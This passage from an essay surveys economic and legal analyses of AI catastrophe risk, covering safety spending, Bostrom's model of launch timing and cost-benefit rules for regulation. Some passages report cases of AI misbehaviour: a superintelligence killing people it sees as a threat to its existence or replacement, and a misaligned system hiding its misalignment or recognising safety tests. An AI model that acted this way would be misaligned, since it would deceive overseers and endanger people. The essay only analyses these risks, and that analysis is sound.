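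Other models also have to assume how much safety research reduces risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among making AI more capable, safety research, and serving customers. If the lab diverts computing power from customers to safety research, and does most of this early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater to begin with. These effects are far larger than any in Jones's paper, but they follow from how Gan calibrated the link between safety knowledge and risk. The more useful result is that taking computing power only from customers does nearly as well as the best rule tested that also slows capability research, with a difference of at most one percentage point.

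More spending might even increase the risk. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarised Jones's paper on the EA Forum, and a commenter asked what the paper assumed about risk reduction per dollar. The commenter pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse, and would be very concerned if a government started spending $100 billion a year. In Jones's formula, however, spending can only lower the risk.

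### Asteroid defence as a test

Governments already spend money on defence against asteroids, which, like AI, could kill everyone. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) uses this example to ask whether governments behave as his calculation recommends. She calls his core message, that society should invest significantly against AI risk, "incontrovertible", but questions whether people value protection from extinction at the prices that agencies use for car safety.

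In 2005, Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of near-Earth objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015. In 2022, a NASA spacecraft changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier puts American spending on planetary defence at under $2 billion from 2015 to 2024 and about $300 million in 2025, and uses a generous total of $3 billion.

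She then estimates the risk. An asteroid that causes mass casualties in one region strikes about once in 20,000 years, and the United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface. One that might end civilisation strikes about once in 700,000 years. The yearly danger to the United States is therefore

(1/20,000 × 2%) + 1/700,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million

Chevalier guesses that the spending has permanently halved this danger. Over Jones's ten-year horizon, the reduction is 12 in a million. Across 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,100 lives in expectation, so $3 billion works out to roughly $0.75 million per life. The comparable figure in Jones's model is $7.5 million, because people will have 30 of their 40 years left when the danger arrives. By this measure, the United States pays a tenth of what his approach recommends.

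The $0.75 million figure is very sensitive to its assumptions. Chevalier counts a strike by a city-killer anywhere in the United States as the death of all 340 million Americans. Without the city-killers, the same $3 billion saves about 2,400 lives at $1.2 million each. If the programme works only against asteroids of the size NASA has deflected, and such a strike would kill a million Americans, it saves an expected five lives at $600 million each, far more than any agency would pay. Other assumptions lower the figure. If the danger has halved permanently, the benefits continue well beyond ten years, and counting 50 years of them would cut the cost per life to a fifth.

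The cost of saving a life also differs from the value people place on it. Wolfers (2026) calculates in *Behind Every Number is a Person* that Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, but it doesn't mean Americans value their lives at only that much. Airbags are a bargain, and once every car has them there are no more to buy. Chevalier's inference requires constant returns, meaning that another $3 billion spent on asteroids would save as many lives as the first. She states this assumption and accepts that returns may be worse, which would raise the implied value of a life. Even so, she thinks spending is probably low by the standard of ordinary VSL estimates.

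### Why governments might spend so little

One of Chevalier's explanations is that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, in which case Jones's method overstates what they would pay. But many people hold the opposite view, and we can't infer from a small budget which view voters hold.

Alternatively, people may care a great deal about extinction but be unable to judge very small probabilities, so they put little pressure on politicians. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA and only 9% said NASA shouldn't do it. This fits her explanation, though respondents give up nothing by calling something a priority. She expects the problem to be worse for AI. Astronomers can calculate how often asteroids strike, whereas estimates of AI risk are subjective, so voters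 can't check whether their government is spending enough.

Her other explanation is free riding. Americans who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves and their neighbours, whereas deflecting an asteroid or making AI safe protects every country, including those that pay nothing. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, in line with Europe's lower VSL estimates, and other countries spend almost nothing.

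This explains the small world total well, but the American figure less well. The calculation that gives $0.75 million already ignores foreigners, so if the number is right, the United States spends too little even for a country that cares only about its own citizens. It could be hoping that other countries will act, but hardly any are.

With AI, countries can also work against each other. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrains AI development at great cost, poorer countries with more to gain from growth may take more risks and undo part of the benefit. Jones sees the same problem among companies. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab does best to keep racing, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. He suggests taxing the chips that run AI to pay for safety research. He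 also compares AI with nuclear weapons, which countries have controlled through treaties and institutions, but asks whether that could work if eight billion people had access to the button.

### What people say and what they spend

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers who had presented papers at major conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Like the Pew survey on asteroids, this one measures priorities but not how much people think should be spent. The 72% would include both a researcher who wants safety spending to double and one who wants it to rise a thousandfold.

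Estimates of actual spending are rough. The title of the forum post by Impatient_Longtermist puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold. Impatient_Longtermist reads Jones as recommending that the United States spend between $290 billion and $1.5 trillion a year. If both claims are right, spending in 2025 was below $290 million measured against the lower figure, or below $1.5 billion measured against the higher one. This is weak evidence from a post written with the help of AI, and any total depends on what counts as safety work. But even $1.5 billion is about 0.005% of American GDP. In January 2026, Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

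Governments may be moving in the opposite direction. Chevalier notes that Congress and the president maintained funding for planetary defence in the 2026 US budgets but cut funding for AI risk. The asteroid programme cost about $300 million in 2025, though the danger it addresses is hundreds of times less likely over a decade than the 1% AI risk in Jones's baseline.

The mistake in Jones's equation therefore matters less at present levels of spending. The United States spends at most 1/200 of the 1% of GDP that he recommends. A few good uses for the money would be enough to justify doubling or tripling such a small sum, but justifying the full $300 billion a year would take much more.

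### Whether money is the right tool

Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones and Chevalier present at a conference on transformative AI, doubts that the real choice is how much to spend on research. He says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that society isn't doing so because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the main sacrifice for safety is lost growth and medical progress, which Jones's budget leaves out.

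Gans sees this economic value as a reason for optimism. He is responding to the argument that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it sees them as a threat to its existence. He replies that people have no reason to threaten something so valuable to them, so the AI has no need to kill them. In his view, the danger would arise only if AI stopped being economically valuable.

This answers only the worry about an AI that acts out of fear. Jones is also concerned about two dangers that don't depend on fear: people using AI to make a lethal virus, and a superintelligence wiping out humanity without malice. The reply also treats AI as a single thing that people either keep or destroy. Companies routinely retire one model when a better one is ready, so a particular system can face replacement even if AI as a whole is enormously valuable. Gans himself wants more attention given to malicious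 use of AI, which he expects to become dangerous before any superintelligence does.

Wolfers is more sympathetic to Jones. In September 2026 he published *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, which applies the reasoning behind airbags to AI. At $10 million per life, the 5,000 lives that airbags save each year are worth $50 billion, over eight times what the airbags cost. He cites Jones's figure of 1% of GDP, more than $300 billion a year, as a conservative amount to spend on AI safety. He suggests that people should pay for it as they pay for airbags they may never need.

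The comparison with airbags is a good answer to anyone who thinks that pricing lives is callous or that precautions are anti-technology. It is weaker support for spending $300 billion a year on AI safety, because engineers can count the lives that airbags save but not the lives that this spending would save. To break even at $10 million per life, the spending would have to save 30,000 American lives a year in expectation, lowering each American's annual risk of death by about 0.009 percentage points. To match the return on airbags, it would have to save 250,000 lives a year.

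A few days later, Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, addressed the worry that guardrails would hurt an economy that has bet so much on AI. He thinks Americans should be more comfortable with losing that bet, because the investment equals only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible gains and losses from AI itself are worth quadrillions of dollars or more. On that scale, investors' losses are too small to settle whether guardrails are worthwhile. But his quadrillions include gains as well as losses, among them the longer and healthier lives that advanced AI might bring. A precaution may therefore be cheap if it only costs investors a few trillion dollars, but it could cost far more than the entire investment if it delays those gains for decades.

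## Bostrom's life-expectancy case for launching superintelligence soon

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent AI might learn to prevent most of those deaths, so delaying it could mean losing lives as well as economic growth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk the chance of saving those lives would justify. He counts years of life instead of dollars and takes a person-affecting view, leaving future generations to a later paper. Jones found that longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than faster growth does, and Bostrom bases his whole calculation on longer lives.

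Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better analogy than the Russian roulette some writers use. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. It may make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though the patient could die in the meantime. The average person in Bostrom's calculation has 40 years left, not a few months, so the case for operating depends on how many years success would add.

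### The simple test

Bostrom gets the 40 years by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He then supposes that superintelligence cures ageing, so that everyone's yearly risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. He considers this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

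If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success adds only 20 years, the 1,400 becomes 60 and the cutoff falls to 33%. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, the cutoffs rise to 98.6% and 67%.

Like Jones's cutoffs, the test compares launching now only with never launching, and not with waiting.

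### How long to wait for more safety

Bostrom next lets safety research lower the probability of catastrophe, p, at a continuous rate s. In his model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, before the launch, and at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one.

Waiting one more year lowers the risk by about sp. It also means that 2.5% of people die before the launch, each of whom would have had a 1 − p chance of a very long life. Everyone else gets to live the extra year first, but that is worth only 1/1,400 of the prize. Society should launch when the gain in safety no longer covers the loss:

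sp = m₀(1 − p) − m₁

Solving for p gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + s)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is 0.105 and p* is 19%. The table gives this launch level for several rates of safety progress, along with the best delay for different starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% | Delay from 95% |
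|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

(The web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, on the forum LessWrong, has 14.3 years in the last column for 1% progress. A reader who recreated the model noticed the error, and the formula confirms the reader's 31.4.)

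Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, before they can benefit, while the risk barely falls. When it is very fast, the risk becomes tiny within a year or two, and there is no reason to wait longer. Intermediate rates of progress favour longer delays. From a starting risk of 50%, the longest optimal delay is about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

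The model overstates the harm of waiting, however. Its constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years but far too many early deaths. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a ten-year delay. A death rate of 1% allows for today's population getting older during the wait. At that rate, with 10% yearly safety progress, the best delay rises from 8 months to almost nine years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 years to about 17 for a starting risk of 50%.

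### Discounting, better lives and curvature over life-years

Bostrom then adds three refinements, and this table shows their cumulative effect. The first column of numbers gives the cutoff if waiting brings no extra safety, and the others give the best delays if the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Model | Cutoff with no safety progress | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
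| Life-years only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life also twice as good after launch | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| With curvature over life-years also added | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the acceptable risk. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 32.6 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth 18.2. Success therefore makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times, and the acceptable risk falls by more than half.

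A better life after the launch favors launching sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, it is best to wait whenever the risk is above 34%, however good that life would be. If the risk starts at 50%, it is worth waiting 3.6 years even for an infinitely good life, because waiting makes people more likely to get it.

Doubling the quality of life is a big assumption. In Jones's model with γ = 2, even unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better. If superintelligence improved life by only that much, the cutoff would be 52% instead of 72%, and the delay from a 50% risk would be 9.8 years instead of 6.7. People who expect AI to end illness and grief as well as poverty may reasonably hope for more than a sixth, but the evidence on consumption doesn't support a doubling.

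Discounting can also change direction. If life after the launch is no better than life now, a higher discount rate always delays the launch, because it shrinks the value of the distant extra years. But if life after the launch is much better, impatient people also want the improvement sooner. Which effect is larger depends on the pace of safety work as well as on the improvement in life. If life becomes q times as good, a higher discount rate brings the launch forward when

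s > (m₀ − m₁)/(q − 1)

With q = 2, that requires the risk to fall by more than about 2.4% a year. Bostrom's tables include cases above and below this rate. When the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. When the starting risk is 80% and falls by 1% a year, the same change lengthens the delay from 21.9 years to 31.4.

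The last refinement is curvature over life-years, the idea that each extra year adds less value the longer a life gets. Bostrom points out that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, even with $10,000 added to the prize. He uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. The value of a life is then proportional to its length (after discounting and adjusting for quality) raised to the power 0.74.

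A person with this curvature is still very willing to take risks. Doubling their remaining years multiplies the value of those years by 2^0.74, or 1.67, so they would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange. Someone who would accept no more than 20% has a curvature of about 0.68, and for them the cutoff in the last row of the table falls from 61% to 34%. Bostrom's conclusion that risk aversion doesn't radically change the results holds for the estimates he uses, but not for people who are much more cautious.

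Even after all these refinements, the best launch date in the model comes while the danger is still high. With 10% yearly safety progress and a starting risk of 50%, the risk at that date is 20.6%. Bostrom also argues that giving priority to the worse off would make the best date earlier.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that superintelligence is ready to launch today and that safety improves at a steady pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a model with two phases. In the first, developers can't yet build the dangerous system, so safety researchers have to study weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but hasn't been widely deployed, so researchers can test it directly and use it to help with their work. He expects this to bring a burst of progress, or "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns.

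In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, the first phase lasts five years and lowers the risk by 10% a year. In the second phase, once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for five more years and 2% after that. The first 16 months of the second phase cut the remaining risk almost in half, while 16 months at the first phase's rate would cut it by only 13%. The best pause before deployment is under four months if today's risk is 20%, and 16 months if it is 50%.

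Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that society should move quickly until the system exists and then be ready to slow down. If society can also shorten the first phase, the best policy in the same scenario with a 20% starting risk is to skip that phase and then pause for 16 months. Launch then comes four years sooner, at a risk of 10.5% instead of 8.2%.

The precise lengths of these pauses mean little, because they mostly follow from the assumptions. In his main table for the eight scenarios, 32 of the 44 recommended pauses end exactly when one of the assumed periods of faster progress ends. The advice to hurry also depends on assuming that the windfall will be just as large if the preparatory work never happens. If researchers need those five years to learn what to test for, skipping them would waste much of the windfall.

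The advice also works only if someone can pause at the right moment. Bostrom thinks the most attractive option is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, so a 16-month pause would need rivals or governments to cooperate. Developing AI quickly without that cooperation could leave no time to slow down in the final stages.

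The best length of pause also depends on ordinary mortality. If anti-ageing medicine cut death rates to the level that gives a 1,400-year life expectancy before deployment, the 16-month pause in the scenario above would grow to about six years. Bostrom adds that even before such medicine existed, people who became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years might prefer to launch in 50 years, since most of them could expect to live that long. But he thinks it more likely that systems close to superintelligence will at first make the world more dangerous, through new bioweapons or war, which favours shorter pauses.

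### What safety tests add

A decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous a system is should let the launch date depend on test results. Bostrom models this uncertainty with seven possible starting risks, from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. In his model, researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk when tested fails 30% of the time, so the tests identify very dangerous systems fairly well but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

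In the scenario with a five-year first phase and 10% yearly progress, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. If the system already exists today, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both cases because they wait longer when a system fails its tests and less when it passes. The gains are at most 3.6% of expected utility, and Bostrom attributes their small size partly to his tests being infrequent and insensitive.

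Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if people act on the results. Tests are also less informative if an AI can recognise them. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of Bostrom and of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the mathematician Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its misalignment. In Bostrom's model, a dangerous system cannot do this and fails tests as often as its true risk implies.

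### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. For example, a pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one. If warnings go unheeded but no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose influence. Badly written rules might add paperwork without reducing danger. Development could move to less cooperative countries, into secret programmes, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. Countries might cheat on an international agreement, or fight over accusations of cheating.

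Other items concern what happens during the pause. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A recession could make politics more hostile, enforcement could require a dangerously powerful state, and risks that better AI might have reduced would last longer. Campaigning could also radicalise some people and lead AI companies to unite against safety researchers. Finally, a temporary pause might become permanent. Bostrom suggests this could happen if the people in charge are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, since each new group of them may find its own reasons to wait.

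All of these are plausible, but he gives no probabilities for them and includes none of them in his models. Hurrying can also backfire, for instance by intensifying the same international competition, but he doesn't list the ways it could. He does acknowledge that even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety work. The list is therefore useful for designing a pause, but it doesn't show whether a pause would do more harm than good.

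### Whether only existing people should count

Much of the criticism is that the calculation leaves out future people. Häggström finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work on the vast number of possible future people helped to found longtermism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in the comments on the web version that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. That is a fair objection to the simple test, under which a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable for a 3% chance of very long lives. If an earlier generation had faced that choice and followed the test, people today would almost certainly not exist.

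Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a more plausible view, but worth examining separately. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they weigh all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments don't give future people equal weight, but said that caring less about them is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Another commenter doubted that people care strongly about the distant future, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which respondents did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

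The results change a great deal if people care even a little about future generations. One LessWrong commenter reran the life-years model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a 20% starting risk and 10% yearly safety progress, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their remaining life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the model's formula the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. The commenter's method always gives up the full 10%, even when waiting does not reduce the risk, so the delays it produces in those cases are not meaningful.

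### Doubts about the medical gains

The calculation also depends on superintelligence being the only route to much longer lives. One LessWrong commenter objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to defeat ageing without superintelligence in the next few decades. Others asked why he ignored cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope that future technology can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would be a reason to wait longer. He thinks cryonics may already work, but hardly anyone signs up for it, and he called progress on longevity slow. He added that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come first.

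Superintelligence may also fail to deliver the gains. Suppose a launch that kills nobody has only a 10% chance of extending lives to 1,400 years and otherwise leaves people with their usual 40. Without discounting, the average is 176 years, and any risk below 77% passes the simple test. With a 3% discount rate, the cutoff falls to 7%. Anyone who discounts the future therefore needs to be fairly confident that superintelligence would extend lives before accepting a large risk.

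Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher than his cutoffs, plausibly as high as 100%. This assumes that the survivors would have lives worth living, but a LessWrong commenter described a future in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If half of all catastrophes left people alive for 1,400 years, in lives as bad as today's are good, the 97% cutoff would fall to 65%.

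### What life-years leave out

In the LessWrong discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things other than long and pleasant lives, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and he left the wish for the world not to end for a future analysis of existential risk.

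That last answer is wrong about where the objection belongs. A living person's wish that humanity should continue is an interest of someone who already exists, so it belongs in a person-affecting calculation. Opposing wishes don't cancel it out either, since hardly anyone has an equally strong wish for humanity to end.

Häggström makes a similar complaint, and guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse to live to 1,000. He has no survey to support this. A defender could reply that people misjudge their own interests, but Häggström considers overruling them on a matter this serious an unacceptable kind of paternalism. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom told Kulveit that the patient in his comparison presumably makes the final decision, and that one can analyse the trade-offs without settling who should decide about AI.

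### Whether a 97% risk is acceptable

Another LessWrong reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Under that definition, the simple test would approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find that horrifying. But anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, because some people would be certain to survive.

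Bostrom replied that it would be highly misleading to say the test shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and his later models include some of what it omits. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. The reader answered that the problem remains in the later models, though with smaller percentages. For example, with a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly safety progress, the best time to launch under the life-years model is when the risk is still 32%.

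He is right that an average can't settle what is acceptable. But his abstract goes further than his reply, concluding that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". It also opens by stating the surgery comparison as fact, before mentioning the person-affecting view. Many people will have read little else of the paper, since the economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced it in February by quoting the abstract in its post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

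This is why Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that society should hurry, and the modest one is that he has only explored what one moral view implies. Kulveit expected other people to use the paper in the same way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström fears that it will nonetheless encourage people like Amodei, and he notes that some of its results favour an immediate launch even at a 95% risk. Those results hold only if waiting brings no extra safety and people don't discount the future at all. With a 3% discount rate, the best choice in the same model changes from launching immediately to never launching.

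## Impact assessments and liability rules that price AI catastrophe

Regulators in the United States and Europe routinely estimate the costs and benefits of major rules before adopting them, so monetary values for catastrophe could in principle enter the law directly, but this has rarely happened. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, found no public regulatory analysis that tried to value the regulation of misaligned AI, and the AI rules described below fit that pattern.

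### What official analyses count

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for its proposed AI Act mainly put monetary values on compliance costs. Supplying an average high-risk system, a category that covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing, would cost an extra €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these would add 5% to 9% to the system's price of about €170,000. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The Commission described the benefits for safety and fundamental rights in words and did not put a monetary value on an AI catastrophe.

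This reflects the worries of the law's supporters, who suggested that discrimination was a greater threat than extinction, according to CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*. The proposal also came out more than a year before ChatGPT. The European Parliament and the member states later added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, partly because they might be hard to control, but the 2021 figures don't cover those duties. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) complain that even the final Act doesn't directly confront human extinction.

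In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 that would have required developers of the most powerful models to report on their work and safety tests. Critics focused on the paperwork. *AI 2027*, a commentary that opposes such rules, cites an estimate of up to 1,140 hours of compliance work per business, which would cost up to $114,000 at $100 an hour.

California came closer to dealing with catastrophe. Its Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The $500 million was only a threshold for applying the law, and 50 deaths valued at $10 million each would reach it. Druzin and colleagues quote passages from the legislature's analyses that include both the aim of preventing catastrophe and the Chamber of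 Commerce's warning about lost innovation, without a dollar value for either.

One reason for the gap is that the federal requirement for cost-benefit analysis applies to rules that agencies write, not to laws that Congress or a state legislature passes. An agency that does nothing about a danger usually doesn't have to write an analysis. Phillips-Robins adds that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero, and that voters rarely reward politicians for preventing something decades away.

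### Circular A-4 and its reversal

The federal rules for these analyses are in Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version uses the 3% and 7% discount rates described earlier. In 2023 OMB replaced it with a version that lowered the main rate to 2%, put more emphasis on effects abroad and in the distant future, and let agencies give extra weight to gains for poorer people. LawAI, a research institute, had asked OMB to go further by explicitly including catastrophic and existential risks and not discounting irreversible effects.

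According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to all other final rules from January 2025, and OMB rescinded it in February 2025. A White House executive order had required OMB to restore the 2003 text. Susan Dudley, who once led the office that reviews federal rules, told E&E News in *Trump's 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* that revoking the 2023 version was the right thing to do.

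The change of discount rate matters less for AI than disagreement about the size of the risk. At a 2% rate, preventing a death 20 years from now counts 67% as much as preventing one today. The figure is 55% at 3% and 26% at 7%. The choice of rate therefore changes the value of a precaution by a factor of 2.6 at most, while estimates of AI risk differ by factors of hundreds.

The same order also requires agencies to remove ten existing rules for each new one, which may matter more. This requirement depends on the number and cost of rules, not their benefits, so agencies would still have to remove ten rules to issue one whose benefits were a thousand times its costs.

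Agencies have also become warier of pricing deaths. In 2026, EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from fine particles and ozone because it found them too uncertain, even though the health effects of fine particles are among the best studied in regulation. An agency that takes this view is unlikely to price extinction by AI.

### Break-even analysis

An agency that can't estimate a rule's benefits can use break-even analysis, which calculates how large the benefits would have to be to equal the rule's costs. The Department of Homeland Security often used this method for anti-terrorism rules after 2001.

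Suppose an AI safety rule costs $1 billion a year. A catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans, valued at $10 million each, is a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by

$1 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion = 1 in 3.4 million

By the same method, the $114,000 reporting burden on one company breaks even at about 1 in 30 billion.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, explains when this kind of reasoning works. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the agency should go ahead, even if it has no idea where in that range they fall. The method fails when the range is so wide that it includes both trivial and enormous effects. In the AI example, the range also includes harm. Nobody can show that a given rule lowers the risk by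 less than 1 in 3.4 million, or that it doesn't raise the risk by that much. The method could therefore justify both a rule forcing laboratories to publish their research and a rule forcing them to keep it secret.

One remedy is to compare the required reduction with the total risk. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, roughly what Jones assumes, a rule costing $1 billion a year has to remove 1/3,400 of that risk to justify its cost. That seems achievable for one rule, but a thousand such rules, costing $1 trillion a year, would together have to remove 29% of the risk, which is much harder to believe.

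An agency can also break the effect into steps that it can check. Take a rule that requires safety tests before release, and suppose that:

- half of the risk comes from developers the rule covers
- the tests catch 10% of dangerous systems
- developers act on half of those warnings
- in a fifth of those cases, they wouldn't have found the problem anyway

Multiplying these gives a 0.5% cut in the risk, or 1 in 200,000 a year, which is 17 times the cut needed for the rule to pass. These numbers are invented, but it is possible to get real ones. Researchers can plant dangerous behaviour in a model and count how often the tests find it, and inspectors can check what companies did after earlier warnings.

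In the same breakdown, a rule loses its whole gain if it shifts some work to developers it doesn't cover and raises the risk from them by just 1%. Evidence about such side effects is therefore as valuable as evidence about the tests themselves.

### McGinnis's case against regulation

The law professor John McGinnis thinks the side effects and lost benefits of regulation are decisive. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he calls the case against current regulation "overwhelming". He argues that regulators would hold back useful work because they can't tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the danger is neither imminent nor probable. He adds that national rules might help rogue nations overtake democracies, and that international rules would fail because no country can verify what another is researching. He would rather subsidise AI that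 poses no existential threat and delay regulation until regulators know more.

His point about lost benefits is strong, and a billion-dollar compliance bill understates those losses. About 3 million Americans die each year, or 8,400 a day. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, a rule that delays it by one day results in 4,200 more deaths, a loss of $42 billion at $10 million each. To break even, the rule has to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 81,000. That reduction is still small, but it is about 40 times what would justify the billion-dollar rule in a year. A one-year delay would require a reduction of about 1 in 220.

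The rest of the argument is weaker. Cost-benefit analysis has to count a risk at whatever probability the evidence supports, even when there is no consensus about it. McGinnis could reasonably call the danger remote in 2022, but the expert panel surveyed in 2026 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% if progress is rapid. His subsidies would also require someone to decide which AI is safe, which he thinks regulators can't do.

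An article in Lawfare criticizes waiting for better numbers, pointing out that regulators have often struggled to quantify risks exactly. It also challenges the principle that the state shouldn't restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, arguing that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws.

### The reply from precaution

Druzin and colleagues answer McGinnis with the precautionary principle. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Druzin and colleagues argue that this rule has become a general principle of international law and applies beyond the environment. They also argue that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk.

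Cost-effectiveness analysis is a weaker test than cost-benefit analysis because it identifies the cheapest way to reach a goal without assessing whether the goal is worth the cost. Druzin and colleagues therefore think a state can owe its people protection without first proving that the benefits exceed the costs. They cite European courts, which have given public health precedence over economic interests.

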